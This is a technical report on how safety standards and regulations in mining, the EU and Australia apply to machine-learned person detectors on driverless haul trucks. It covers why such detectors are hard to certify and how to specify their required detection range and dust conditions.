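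How good the detector has to be depends on a risk assessment. For each hazard, the assessors estimate how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, then reduce the risk until it is acceptable. ISO (2019) requires a written record of the results, but the clause sets no threshold for "acceptable". Two builders can therefore comply with very different detectors. A builder whose loaders run behind gates can argue that there will be nobody to detect, while one whose trucks share roads with pickups has to rely more on detection and needs stronger evidence that it works.

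The parts of the control system that keep people safe must also meet a functional safety level. The first edition of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017) requires the "appropriate functional safety performance level", and the current edition keeps this rule. The rule cites ISO 13849, ISO 19014, IEC 62061 and IEC 61508 as examples but does not specify which level to meet.

The requirements for braking are more exact, but they exclude the time taken to detect an obstacle. ISO 17757 measures a driverless machine's braking performance from the moment the brakes receive the on-board command. On a staffed machine, the measurement starts when the operator presses the pedal, so it also excludes the operator's reaction time. A driverless truck that detects a person three seconds late at 40 km/h travels 33 metres in that time and can still pass the brake test.

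The 2019 revision dealt mainly with other matters. ISO's list of the main changes covers electromagnetic compatibility, brake and steering tests, radio equipment, cybersecurity, and a form for builders to show conformity with each requirement. In October 2020, ISO was looking for ideas for further revisions, according to *International activities* (Burgess-Limerick, 2020), but the 2019 edition is still current.

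*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes Performance Requirement 5A, a document from a mining industry group, the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table. The document gives developers a method for specifying the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a machine is designed to operate. The method covers systems that warn of collisions or intervene to prevent them, and it uses scenarios from real surface and underground mines. A mine could use it to specify dust conditions in a purchase contract, which ISO 17757 does not require.

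### What the functional safety standards cover

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry. ISO 13849 applies to machinery and grades safety functions from a to e, and ISO 19014 adapts this grading to earth-moving machines. The draft revision of its first part, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2024), contains a method for working out how much each control function must reduce risk. Part 2 covers how to evaluate the level a finished design achieves. ISO has prepared a final draft of part 5, which lists required levels for common functions and types of machine so that builders need not derive each one.

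The choice between these standards is unclear even to specialists. Mining Magazine quotes the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, on a "lack of clarity regarding what applies to autonomous systems in mining".

In *An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines*, Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen (2020) reviewed the standards for driverless machines in several industries. They concluded that detecting people calls for Performance Level d, because a collision with a heavy machine can kill. They also found that no standard defined the outdoor conditions in which a sensor had to achieve that level. A requirement might include operation in fog, for example, without stating the fog's density, the droplet size or the lighting.

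The missing definition matters because a builder could truthfully describe a sensor as tested in dust even if it worked well at 100 metres' visibility but was useless at 30. Between those two conditions, the lidar signal from a person 50 metres away falls about a thousandfold.

Rules for driverless forklifts and similar factory vehicles are much more specific. According to a review by Tiusanen and colleagues, the standard ISO 3691-4 requires level d for the function that detects a person and stops the vehicle. In a restricted zone, the standard limits speed to 1.2 metres per second with person detection and 0.3 without. A haul truck at 40 km/h travels at about 11 metres per second, so neither limit is practical on a haul road. The review found that safety concepts based on a machine's own sensors were limited to indoor use because the necessary sensors were only suitable indoors. For machines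 working intensively outdoors, the standards relied on keeping people and machines apart.

### What the detection standards test

ISO 16001 covers sensors and cameras that help the operator of an earth-moving machine notice people and objects nearby. The standard (ISO, 2017) provides tests of whether an object detection system (ODS), the sensors and processing that together report an object, reliably detects objects in its detection zone. It also covers operator warnings, system reliability and environmental specifications. The Finnish review included ISO 16001 and found no standard definition of outdoor conditions, so passing the ISO 16001 tests does not correspond to any agreed dust density or level of darkness. IEC TS 62998, a specification for sensors that protect people, takes a different approach to testing.

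The newer ISO 21815 series covers systems that warn of a collision or act to prevent it. Part 3, *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO, 2023), applies to forward and reverse motion. It describes a system that assists an operator, who remains responsible for safety. A driverless truck has no operator on board to notice what the system misses, so compliance with ISO 21815 is weaker evidence of safety for a driverless truck than for a staffed one.

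Rollins writes in a trade-press article that the series covers detection zones, levels of collision risk, system limitations, warnings, stopping performance and functional safety. Rollins does not list dust or darkness as test conditions. They probably count as limitations that the builder has to declare, and Rollins notes that each haul road still has its own visibility constraints and weather.

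### A draft for failures without a fault

Performance Levels do not cover misses by a detector that is working as built. ISO is drafting a standard for this kind of hazard in earth-moving machinery, ISO/CD 6135, *Earth moving machinery*. It applies the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) approach that ISO 21448 established for road vehicles, which addresses wrong results from systems in which nothing has broken. ISO opened the committee's consultation on the draft on 19 May 2026.

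ISO 6135 will set general principles for designing and testing such functions and for monitoring them in operation. ISO 19014 covers equipment faults. ISO 6135 will not apply to machines built before its publication, so the thousands of driverless trucks already at work are exempt, but its processes will apply when somebody adapts an existing system for a different operational design domain (ODD). Moving a fleet from a damp pit to a dusty one might qualify, if the builder has defined the ODD precisely enough to distinguish the two conditions.

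A second draft, ISO 25366, is at an earlier stage. According to ISO, it describes how to verify automated control systems using techniques from human factors, the study of how people perform tasks. It covers systems that replace or enhance an operator's performance, including what the draft calls "indeterminate safety control systems" developed under ISO 6135. The aim seems to be to assess the machine partly as one would assess a driver.

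### Australian mining law

Western Australia has the most experience of regulating driverless haulage, which is widely used in its iron ore mines. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), provides the state's guidance. A court may treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and how to control it, although the code is not law. A mine may use another method if the result is at least as safe.

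The code predates the work health and safety laws that replaced the relevant parts of the state's mining safety laws on 31 March 2022. The department's *Codes of practice* page describes earlier guidance as still valid, and in February 2025 WorkSafe Western Australia was still publishing the 2015 text, with its references to the old Act. Inside State Government's *New Code of Practice released for WA mining sector safety* describes a newer state code that covers roads and traffic at mines in general.

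The 2015 code divides the work between "system builders" and "system operators". Builders should choose the standards the system will meet, set its performance specifications and tell the mine about any remaining risk. Operators should assess the risks at their own site, learn the system's limitations, train everyone and keep the machines within specification. Together, the controls should make the mine at least as safe as it would reasonably be with human drivers. One suggested control is to stop operations in adverse weather.

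The code also suggests which incidents a mine must report, including a truck failing to stop when its on-board control system commands it to. A truck that never detects a person receives no such command, so the mine would probably report the failure to the regulator only if it led to a collision or a near miss that somebody noticed. These reports are therefore a poor measure of how often detectors miss people.

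New South Wales is more explicit about detection and weather. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) states that any resulting increase in the risk to workers is unacceptable. A risk assessment must consider every foreseeable way in which people might meet the machines, and the guideline counts pedestrians with no permission to be there. The assessment should also cover perception systems and, on the surface, changes in the weather. When a mine introduces the machines, it has to review its hazard plans and consider how "all anticipated environmental conditions" affect their performance. (The guideline cites a 2014 mines regulation, which the NSW Government's *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Regulation 2022* (2022) has since superseded.)

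Under the guideline, mines should also identify critical controls, whose absence or failure would greatly increase the risk, and routinely check that they still work. A detector that a mine relies on to protect people should count as a critical control. The mine would then need to check detection throughout the machine's life, and a test on a clear day would not reveal much about how well the detector works in dust.

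### European machinery law and the word "self-evolving"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It binds companies that sell machines in the EU, wherever they build them. For autonomous mobile machines, it accepts an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, equipment on the machine that detects people, animals and other obstacles nearby, or both. A loader in an enclosed zone can therefore comply without detecting people.

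For most machinery, the builder assesses its own design and declares that it conforms. The European Parliament's summary lists six higher-risk categories for which an independent body must do the assessment. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in.

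A network that adjusts its weights while the truck is working clearly falls into these categories. But engineers usually train a detector, freeze its weights and install the same copy on every truck. Intertek (2025), a testing company, describes two readings of the law. On the narrow reading, only systems that keep learning in operation are self-evolving, so a frozen detector does not count. On the broad reading, which Intertek favours, the answer depends mainly on what the system can do, rather than on when it learns.

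The ordinary meaning of the words supports the narrow reading, because a frozen detector's behaviour stays the same until somebody replaces it. The drafting history also supports it, because the Commission's 2021 proposal listed all AI systems that ensure safety functions and the legislators replaced this with the narrower phrase. ISO's draft 6135 also pairs "self-evolving behaviour" with "online learning" and excludes machines that learn outside the development phase, though it has no authority over EU law.

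The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. An independent examiner is useful because nobody wrote down how the detector recognises a person, and freezing the weights does not change that. Intertek also points out that very few AI applications keep learning in operation, so the narrow reading would leave the two categories almost empty. (Intertek sells testing and certification, and the broad reading would create more demand for both.)

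The distinction between frozen and continuously learning detectors is less clear if a builder retrains its detector every month on recordings from the fleet and sends the new weights to the trucks. Each version is frozen, but over a year the detector changes as much as one that learns continuously. The narrow reading still fits the text better, but a builder who relies on it to skip the independent assessment risks a court disagreeing.

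Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* tracks the Commission's forthcoming guide. On 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the regulation applies, the editors had not fully approved the chapter on AI safety functions and were still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines. The Commission's guide will not be binding, and the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) leave binding interpretation to the Court of Justice.

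Technical standards are also behind. In January 2025, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to cover AI safety functions in machinery. At the expert group's meeting that April, the standards bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI and suggested that few machines used AI-based safety systems. An independent examiner may therefore have to assess a detector without an agreed European test for it.

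The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects which detectors count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes an AI safety component in machinery as high-risk if the machinery law requires an independent assessment. Builders of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, and demonstrate accuracy and robustness. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, a frozen detector could be exempt from both the independent assessment and these duties.

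Under the Act, the duties for AI in products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. The machinery rules apply first on either timetable. At the April 2025 meeting, Ireland asked how a machine would comply with both laws and whether it would need two independent bodies, but the Commission had no definitive reply.

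### What a mine must show before it starts

Western Australia's 2022 regulations require a mine to have a safety management system before mining begins, according to Safety Solutions' *WA launches Mine Safety Management System code of practice* (2022). The 2015 code is the most detailed guide to what a driverless project should document. Under the old Act, a company submitted a project management plan for a new mine, or an addendum when it introduced driverless machines at an existing one.

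The plan had to describe the system's limitations, its safety functions and backups, the standards it met, and how the mine would commission and maintain it. A detailed risk assessment and the test protocols went into appendices. The Department of Mines and Petroleum did not include a separate heading for obstacle detection, dust or darkness, so evidence about them would have to go under limitations or in the appendices.

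The code bases commissioning tests on procedures the builder recommends, and the mine checks the system against the builder's specifications before accepting it. This is sensible for brakes or radios, which the builder understands best. But if the builder specified detection performance only in clear air, the trucks could pass every test without being tested in dust. The mine would have to identify that gap in its own risk assessment.

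In New South Wales, the regulator can intervene if that assessment is poor. Burns (2022) explains in *Regulatory considerations for automation* that the regulator can prohibit equipment that may expose workers to serious risk, and can issue directions where a mine breaks the regulations. Neither state's guidance gives a maximum miss rate, a dust density or a distance at which a truck must detect a person. The operator of a dusty pit therefore has to set its own dust limit for running the trucks, and be ready to defend that limit to an inspector.

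## Why is a learned detector hard to certify under conventional safety standards?

To certify a truck's braking controller, an assessor examines its specification, code, test records and component failure rates. Several of these steps do not work for a learned detector. Some functional safety standards avoid the problem by forbidding AI outright, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469. TR 5469 is the most direct attempt so far to fit machine learning into functional safety. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

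The argument against certification has five premises. Each is largely true, but each has a reply, and some replies are good enough to change what a builder should do.

### Nobody can write down what a person in dust looks like

Conventional assurance checks software against a complete specification. The specification for a light beam across a tunnel mouth might require the loaders to stop if anything blocks the beam for more than 20 milliseconds. A programmer can turn that requirement into code, and a tester can test the code against it. A reviewer who finds a mistake can point to the sentence the code violates.

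"Detect every person within 60 metres" is a clear requirement, but nobody can break it down into the detailed requirements that conventional standards expect. People kneel, carry pipes, stand half-hidden by a berm and wear overalls the colour of the rock, and dust hides a different part of them each time. TR 5469 gives the example of a person in a wheelchair, whom a definition of "pedestrian" could easily leave out. In machine learning, the choice of training data takes the place of the specification. If the detector misses a kneeling surveyor, engineers can't trace the miss to a violated requirement and can only examine the training data, which may contain too few kneeling people.

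However, safety engineers have never fully specified what counts as a person for conventional sensors either. IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensors such as light curtains and laser scanners, divides person detection into functions that a tester can measure. For instance, a certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. TR 5469 notes that this approach works whatever software is used with the sensor, including AI.

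The reply works well for a scanner because a test object can stand in for a person. In clear air, physics ensures that a scanner that detects a small, dark object will also detect larger, brighter ones at the same distance. There is no such guarantee for a network, and one that recognises an upright mannequin may not recognise somebody kneeling. The reply is therefore useful for a network that only has to find solid objects above a certain size, but much less useful for one that has to recognise people.

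### One picture can run all the code

Developers of conventional safety software trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, then measure how much of the code their tests execute. If a line never runs during testing, either the developers have forgotten a test or the line has no purpose. At the strictest level, they show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a hand-written rule might stop the truck if an object is taller than 30 centimetres, lies on the planned path and is closer than 40 metres. Developers can test this rule with one case in which all three conditions hold and three more in which a different condition fails each time.

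A neural network contains almost no if-then decisions. It runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one picture of an empty road can execute nearly all of its code without testing whether it detects people. The detector's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Testers can instead record which of the network's internal units switch on, but a network with only 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) on-off combinations, too many to test.

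In ordinary software, a few tests can stand for many because, according to TR 5469, the structure of the code partly matches the structure of the problem. For example, a test with a 50-centimetre rock also covers a 60-centimetre rock if the code applies the same rule to both. But a neural network may score the same person quite differently in two almost identical images, so a test on one may not cover the other.

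Code coverage never proved that software is correct, though, and many conventional techniques still apply. TR 5469 reviews each software technique in IEC 61508 and marks most of them as usable for AI components. These include black-box testing, in which testers look only at inputs and outputs, and probabilistic testing, in which they estimate a failure probability from a systematically chosen set of cases. Developers can also check the arithmetic libraries as they would any other code.

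This narrows the problem to the trained weights. It also means that the argument that the weights are safe depends almost entirely on tests of the detector's behaviour, and a detector needs far more tests than the four that were enough for the stopping rule.

### A detector can miss a person with nothing broken

*Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (2024), from the University of Applied Sciences in Osnabrück and the sensor maker SICK, illustrates this premise with a driverless tractor. The builder fits laser scanners that meet the required Performance Level, and the tractor stops whenever they measure an object in its hazard zone. This appears to satisfy the standards, but dust or vegetation can also stop the tractor, because the scanners measure whatever reflects their light. The Performance Level covers faults in the machine's hardware and software,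 not false detections caused by dust.

The tractor in this example stops unnecessarily, which is safe, but its builder will want a dust filter to prevent those stops, and such a filter can also discard the scanner's readings of a person. The scanner's components fail as rarely as before and its self-tests still pass, so its Performance Level doesn't change. The example involves no machine learning. Any outdoor sensor can have the same problem, so a builder cannot avoid it by replacing the network with a hand-written rule.

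Functional safety standards control systematic failures through specifications, traceability, reviews and coverage, which work badly on trained weights. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors. A detector that regularly misses people in grey overalls because its training scenes contained none seems to fit that definition. It is therefore reasonable to say that functional safety already covers the miss as a systematic failure, but this classification does not give the builder a way to prevent it.

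A better reply is to add the missing standard. For road vehicles, SOTIF addresses objects missed when nothing has failed, and IEC TS 62998-1 does something similar for sensors that protect people. It lets a builder define the environmental influences for a particular use, test the sensor against them and assign it a performance class that maps to the safety levels in machine standards. The Osnabrück and SICK researchers linked this to reliability and availability scores calculated from outdoor test data. They treat the sensor and its software as a black box, so a learned detector can be scored like any other. However, no standard yet defines the score that each Performance Level requires, so a builder whose detector scores well still cannot claim Performance Level d.

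### Failures per hour are not misses per encounter

A Performance Level limits dangerous failures per hour, whereas the useful measure of a detector is how many encounters it misses. Converting one into the other requires a third number, the encounter rate:

undetected encounters per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss per encounter

Suppose a detector misses the person in 1% of encounters and each truck works 6,000 hours a year. The last column below shows the Performance Level whose range contains the result.

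| A truck encounters a person | Encounters per hour | Undetected encounters per hour | Matching range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Once a year | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| Once a month | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | a |
| Once every 12-hour shift | 0.083 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | worse than a |

The same detector meets level d behind a well-kept gate but falls below the lowest level on a road shared with people on foot. Its manufacturer therefore cannot give an hourly rate of misses without knowing how often the detector will encounter people at the mine. With one encounter per shift, the detector could miss no more than one person in about 83,000 to stay within the limit for level d.

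Even after the conversion, the two numbers measure different things. If a truck encounters one person a month and each equipment failure lasts 24 working hours, about 5% of failures coincide with an encounter, and the rest do no harm. Every undetected encounter involves a person, so at that mine one undetected encounter per million hours is about twenty times as dangerous as one equipment failure per million hours.

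For safety functions needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits the probability of failure on demand, a more suitable measure for a detector. Its lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows failure in 1–10% of demands, and SIL 2 allows 0.1–1%. If each encounter counts as a demand, a detector that fails in 1% of encounters is on the border between the two.

This is a good answer for a loader behind gates but not for a truck that encounters people every week, and ISO 13849 has no equivalent measure. The average miss rate also hides the effect of dust. If a detector misses 0.1% of people in clear air and 30% in dust, its average miss rate is 1.6% when one encounter in twenty happens in dust and 6% when one in five does. The builder therefore needs separate encounter rates for clear air and dust.

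Mines will find those rates hard to measure, because when the detector misses a person who carries no transmitter and nobody gets hurt, the encounter may leave no record.

### Retraining changes behaviour everywhere at once

When engineers patch conventional software, they work out which modules the change affects and retest those. They can rely on earlier tests for the rest because that code hasn't changed. Retraining a detector can change all of its weights, so any part of it may behave differently.

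Suppose a detector often misses people who are kneeling, and its engineers add 5,000 scenes of people kneeling to the training set. In a test of 1,000 encounters, the old version missed 40 people and the new one misses 30, but 12 of those 30 could be people whom the old version detected, such as people standing next to a pickup. (These figures are invented.) According to TR 5469, engineers usually design conventional safety measures not to interfere with one another, so they can test each one separately, but training data added to reduce one risk can weaken the protection against another.

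Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, reports that a Cambridge group used the same data to produce networks that behaved differently, just by changing the order of the data during training.

This premise is the easiest of the five to satisfy. The builder can freeze the weights, treat every retrained detector as a new product and repeat all the tests before releasing it. TR 5469 also suggests planning for changes during development, for example with a protocol that sets out what to do when the model changes. Recorded tests are quick to repeat. For example, 10,000 ten-second encounters amount to about 28 hours of data, which a few computers can process overnight.

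Physical tests in dust are more expensive. A builder that retrains the detector every month would have to repeat them each time or argue that the old results still hold. That argument assumes that the new version behaves like the old one in dust, which is what the tests are meant to check.

### The mining industry's answer

A builder can certify the hardware and the ordinary software around a learned detector's neural network, but conventional safety standards provide no way to work out how much the network itself reduces the risk.

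The Global Mining Guidelines Group (GMG) came to a similar view in its September 2021 white paper, *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*. Staff from the mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto led the project, and contributors included Caterpillar, Komatsu, Sandvik and Western Australia's mining regulator. GMG notes that the paper does not necessarily represent their views, and GMG's members did not vote on it, though they do vote on its guidelines.

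In the paper, GMG doubts that non-deterministic software can be credited with much risk reduction. A mine that uses such software therefore has to reduce the risk by other means, such as deterministic software that is independent of it, or mechanical and administrative controls like barriers and rules about who may enter.

GMG's definition of "non-deterministic" covers decisions that come from complex sensor processing, machine learning or both. This conflates two independent properties. Software is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, and it is learned if its behaviour comes from training data.

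| | Same input, same output | Same input, output may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Written by engineers | A rule that stops the truck for any object above a set height | A route planner that tries out random paths |
| Learned from data | A detector with frozen weights | A detector that keeps learning while the truck works |

A frozen detector is deterministic, apart from tiny rounding differences on some processors. If it misses a person, engineers can replay the recording and reproduce the miss. TR 5469 explains that its output only looks random because the surroundings are too complex for anyone to be sure how the model will react to every scene. A manufacturer could truthfully call the detector deterministic, and a mine that took GMG's wording literally might then give it unjustified credit.

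GMG is still right that a mine should be cautious about crediting a learned detector, but for a different reason. Nobody can predict how the detector will respond to a new scene, even though it responds to an old scene the same way every time. Hand-written software that processes data from a dusty scene deserves some of the same caution.

In a 2021 paper, GMG recommended relying on other controls as an interim measure because widely accepted standards for machine learning might take some time to emerge. It is unclear whether GMG has since changed its position. Progress on standards has been slow. A 2022 technical report on machine learning in machinery from the European standards body CEN excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

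### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions and classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes what the AI does and how directly it can affect safety. The mining examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a mine |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A detector that makes a truck brake for a person |
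| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that checks whether mud covers the lidar |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A tool that tunes the stopping rule before release |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps develop a warning display |
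| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often trucks encounter people |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A tyre-wear predictor on a separate computer |

The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the job, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One detector can span several classes, because the code libraries under the network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

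At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. At every other level, Class I can follow the existing standards, while Class II needs additional requirements. ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods for Class III at those levels when it published the report. Outside level D, the scheme also allows only models that finish learning before they go into service.

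A detector that makes a truck brake for people is at level A1, so the remaining question is whether it belongs in Class II or Class III. TR 5469 works through two comparable examples, a road vehicle with a camera and a mobile robot in a warehouse. The robot's cameras feed a network that estimates the distance to each point in the scene. Ordinary software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks it for safety violations and stops the motors if it finds one. TR 5469 classifies both examples as A1 and Class II, on the grounds that methods exist for each relevant property.

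That is a low bar, because the robot's list of properties consists largely of questions, such as how many training images are enough and when verification is complete. The suggested answer to the question about verification includes "predetermined stopping criteria", but the example gives none. The developer of a Class II detector therefore knows what kinds of evidence to collect, but not how much should be enough to satisfy an assessor. The boundary between Class II and Class III also leaves room for judgement. A mining detector might reasonably be Class II in clear air and light dust, where a builder can test it thoroughly, and Class III in dust thicker than anyone has tested.

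TR 5469 is also only a technical report. It contains information rather than requirements, so builders have nothing to comply with and mines cannot demand compliance in a purchase contract.

### What TS 22440 would add

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. They deleted the original single-document project on 6 May 2024 and divided the work into parts. Part 1 will set requirements for the processes, methods and architectures that developers use when AI performs a safety function, when ordinary safety functions supervise AI, or when AI helps to develop either. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, developers are to use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. A truck builder would therefore still need ISO 13849 or an equivalent.

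Part 2 will provide guidance. The British standards body BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application. It had reached the committee draft stage by spring 2026, and the comment period closed on 11 April. Committee drafts can still change a good deal, so a builder who designs a detector around one may have to revise the safety documents.

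TS 22440 seems more likely to specify how developers should manage their work than to set a maximum miss rate or a dust density, since nothing in the published scopes suggests such limits. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 post on a mailing list for system safety specialists, describes the direction as teaching AI developers functional safety management, including tracking requirements and versions and proving that the basic concept is valid. The post raises the question of whether this discipline should extend to AI that provides less risk reduction than SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508.

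### Components that escape scrutiny

Safety engineers concentrate on components that have a safety rating. In road vehicles, ISO 26262 rates hazards by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The ratings run from A to D, and anything below A gets the label QM ("quality management"), meaning that ordinary quality control is enough. Engineers often assume that a QM component needs no further safety analysis.

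Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that this assumption is wrong for AI. They analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A learned perception component classifies roads as suitable or unsuitable. If it misclassifies an unsuitable road, drivers may let go of the wheel when they need to steer. The functional safety analysis rated unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. A SOTIF analysis of the same feature identified a hazard that could cause severe injuries even when no component is broken.

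Abbaspour and colleagues' example shows that a team could follow the functional safety procedure correctly and never examine the hazard. It does not establish that the feature is dangerous, because they assumed that the remaining risk was unacceptable and did not calculate it.

A mine operator could overlook a learned dust filter in the same way. The filter is meant to prevent unnecessary stops, so a builder might class it as a production feature with no safety rating. But it processes the lidar data before the detector does, and if it deletes the echoes from a person, even a perfect detector will miss that person. Under TR 5469 the filter belongs at level A1, with the detector, and the builder should test the two together.

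The detector can also go unrated if the loader works behind gates. If the mine later relaxes that isolation, people on foot will depend on a detector that nobody has assessed for its ability to protect them.

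## How well must the detector perform, and in which conditions?

Before people on foot depend on a truck's detector, someone has to decide how far ahead it must detect a person, in how much dust, and how often it may fail. No mining standard gives these numbers. The most developed method for deriving them comes from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

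### From a hazard to a scenario

ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance. A performance limit is harmless until a triggering condition exposes it. On a haul road, for example, a network might give low confidence scores to people in haze, and the triggering condition might be a dust cloud lit by headlights. The detector then fails to report a person and the truck drives on. Harm follows if the person is in the truck's path and nothing else prevents the collision.

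The standard's work runs roughly as follows:

1. Specify what the function should do and record its known limitations.
2. Identify the hazards and set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum number of collisions per year.
3. Look for performance limits and the conditions that could trigger them, and judge whether the vehicle's response is acceptable.
4. If it is not, improve the system or restrict its use, then update the specification.
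5. Test the vehicle in known scenarios, then search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of.
6. Decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, and monitor the vehicle in service.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. A person standing at night in the dust plume behind another truck is a known hazardous scenario. The builder can shrink the known hazardous set by improving the detector or by keeping trucks out of such dust. The unknown hazardous set might include low sun behind thin dust that hides a reflective vest, which engineers can only deal with once somebody has discovered it. Nobody can show that the unknown set is empty, so the builder has to argue that its remaining risk is acceptable.

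In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) note that the standard lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. They propose a method that combines a Bayesian network, which models how conditions affect perception, with hypothesis tests to pick out the scenes worth examining.

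ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, applies only to road vehicles. In *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, Kumar and Bagalwadi (2025) adapt it to driverless haulage and combine it with two functional safety standards, ISO 19014 and IEC 61508. They use the functional safety standards for hazards caused by failures, such as a dead brake controller. They use the SOTIF analysis for performance limits and for misuse, which could include a supervisor keeping trucks running in dust thicker than the manufacturer allows. They chose the automotive standard because off-highway vehicles had no SOTIF standard of their own, a gap that ISO's draft 6135 is meant to fill.

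One test strategy is to break each hazardous event into the steps that lead to harm, design tests for those steps, and calculate the probability of harm to compare with the acceptance criterion. For a haul truck, the steps might be that a person enters the road, dust hides them, the detector misses them and no other safeguard stops the truck. Gate records can be used to estimate how likely a person is to enter the road, and dust measurements to estimate how likely dust is to hide them, so only the probability that the detector misses them has to come from tests of the detector.

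### How far ahead must the truck detect a person?

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real truck or mine. A truck travelling at speed v, with a total delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs to detect a person at a distance of at least

d = vt + v²/(2a) + m

where m is a safety margin. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a delay of 1.5 seconds uses up 17 metres. Braking at 1.5 m/s² takes another 41, so the truck stops in about 58 metres and needs about 68 with a 10-metre margin. At 20 km/h it stops in about 19 metres and needs about 29.

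Gradient matters as much as speed. If the brakes achieve 1.5 m/s² on level ground, a 10% downhill slope leaves about 0.5 m/s², and the stopping distance from 40 km/h grows to about 135 metres before any safety margin is added. A detector with enough range for level ground may therefore not detect obstacles early enough on a downhill ramp.

This distance also defines a miss exactly. At 40 km/h on the flat, the detector misses a person if it has not confirmed them by the time the truck is 68 metres away, even if it detects them perfectly at 50 metres. If somebody steps out from behind a berm 40 metres ahead, the truck will hit them at about 26 km/h however good the detector is. The mine has to prevent such collisions through lower speeds or better separation, and should not count them as misses.

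### Dust, rain and light as measured quantities

The detector has to work at that distance throughout its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which covers automated road vehicles, is a suitable model for writing an ODD. It requires an objective measurement for every condition, so that a tester can tell whether a scenario lies inside the ODD, outside it or on its boundary.

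"Moderate dust" fails this requirement, because one tester might take it to mean a visibility of 100 metres and another 30.

Even a careful ODD can fail to quantify dust. *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, by Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punekkat, describes the ODD of a 5-kilometre mine tunnel. It gives numbers for humidity (60–95%), temperature and top speed (30 km/h), but only ticks for dust and smoke. A tick may be enough for the paper's aim of finding requirements for running driverless and staffed machines together, but it would be far too broad to specify a detector. In ISO 34503, choosing a general condition includes everything listed under it, so an unqualified tick for dust would include dust too thick for any light to get through.

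BSI's *PAS 1883* (2020), the British specification on which ISO based its standard, offers several usable measures, although BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 and replaced it with a guide to ISO 34503. The 2020 edition measures rain in millimetres per hour, with light rain below 2.5 and heavy rain from 7.6 to 50. It defines daytime as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux, so "low light" covers the two-thousandfold range between them. For particles in the air, it recommends measuring visibility in metres, by the 5% convention, but it lists "sand and dust" only as a category, with no levels.

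The following entries show what a builder could write instead. The limits are invented.

| Vague entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|
| Moderate dust | Visibility of at least 100 m at 40 km/h, averaged over one second along the truck's path |
| Light rain | Up to 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute at a gauge beside the haul road |
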